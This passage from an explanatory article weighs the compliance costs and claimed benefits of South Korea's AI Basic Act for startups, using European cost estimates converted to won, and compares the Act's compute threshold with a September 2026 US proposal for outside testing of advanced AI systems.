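The number is probably older than that chain suggests, because it closely matches the €29,277 in a 2021 study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and its partners prepared for the European Commission. They estimated the work that each proposed duty would require, such as record-keeping and human oversight, and added up the costs for a hypothetical AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. They made the estimate before the EU had settled its law and did not base it on companies' actual spending.

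The €29,300 annual cost is about 50 million won. For a ten-person startup that spends 60 million won per employee, that would be 8% of payroll. It is also more than the Act's maximum fine of 30 million won. Venture-backed companies that raised money in 2026 received an average of 3.7 billion won, so the cost would be little more than 1% of their funding. But a startup with 300 million won in the bank would spend a sixth of its cash, and a second high-risk product could double the cost.

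Haak argues that this kind of cost hurts small firms most because they incur it before they have revenue to cover it. The argument is good wherever the duties apply, but Haak's article argues against the European law and is not a neutral study of it.

The sum doesn't apply directly to South Korea because Korean wages are different, the ministry's guideline lets firms rely on existing staff and documents, and startups without a high-impact product wouldn't pay this cost at all.

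The European Commission's estimate from April 2026 has a similar limitation, because it covers some high-risk systems that already have to follow product safety and quality rules. It puts the additional cost for these systems at €23,850 to €40,400, which includes working out how the law classifies the system and adapting existing quality procedures. A software startup without such procedures would have to create them, which could cost more.

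For Korean startups, €29,300 is best treated as a rough upper estimate of the compliance cost for one high-impact product with ordinary documents. A product that needed extensive testing or redesign could cost more.

### The claimed benefits of going first

Supporters expect the Act to make AI more trustworthy, prepare companies for foreign rules and give South Korea a say in international standards. On the day the law took effect in January, KoreaTechDesk said that startups with transparent systems could gain credibility with foreign partners, that investors might favour well-prepared firms, and that the Act could speed up partnerships in Europe and Japan. It gave no examples.

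Evidence that the Act has increased public trust in AI is weak. Mok notes that South Korea came fourth of 36 countries in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool for 2024, partly because of positive public attitudes to AI. Those attitudes existed before the Act applied, so it can't have caused them. To show a benefit, a survey would have to find that people trusted AI services more after seeing the new notices. The notices could also reduce trust, if the content company was right about customers.

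The claim that the law prepares companies for foreign rules has better support. Choi's view that the EU's August rules would change little is partly a judgement about how well Korean firms had already prepared. The benefit is clearest for labels, since a startup that adds metadata to its pictures can reuse much of that work in Europe. For high-risk AI, the benefit remains a prediction until at least December 2027, and companies that sell only in South Korea won't benefit.

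So far there is little sign that the law has influenced standards abroad. Amazon Web Services praised the year of guidance, not the rules themselves. Although South Korea went first, Choi expects its government to consult the EU's detailed criteria when it revises its provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI.

### A second look in September 2026

The Act attracted new attention in September, when leaders of American AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators test an AI system each time it reached a certain level of ability. OpenAI's Sam Altman and others supported adjusting the pace somewhat. President Trump objected that the United States could fall behind China.

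A report in Financial News said South Korea already had a partly similar law. The Act doesn't slow AI development in general, but it adds safety duties once a system passes a certain threshold. The report also said that AI agents and other new risks still had to be addressed.

Amodei's proposed checkpoints depend on what a system can do, while the Korean rule starts with the computing power used to train it. A very capable model trained with less computing power would face a checkpoint under Amodei's proposal but no extra duties under Article 32.

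In the American debate, some of the companies building the most powerful AI systems now want outside checks, which makes the Act harder to dismiss as peculiar to Korea. The debate does much less to answer Korean startups, whose complaints are about labels, hiring tools and loan software rather than the very large models that Article 32 covers.
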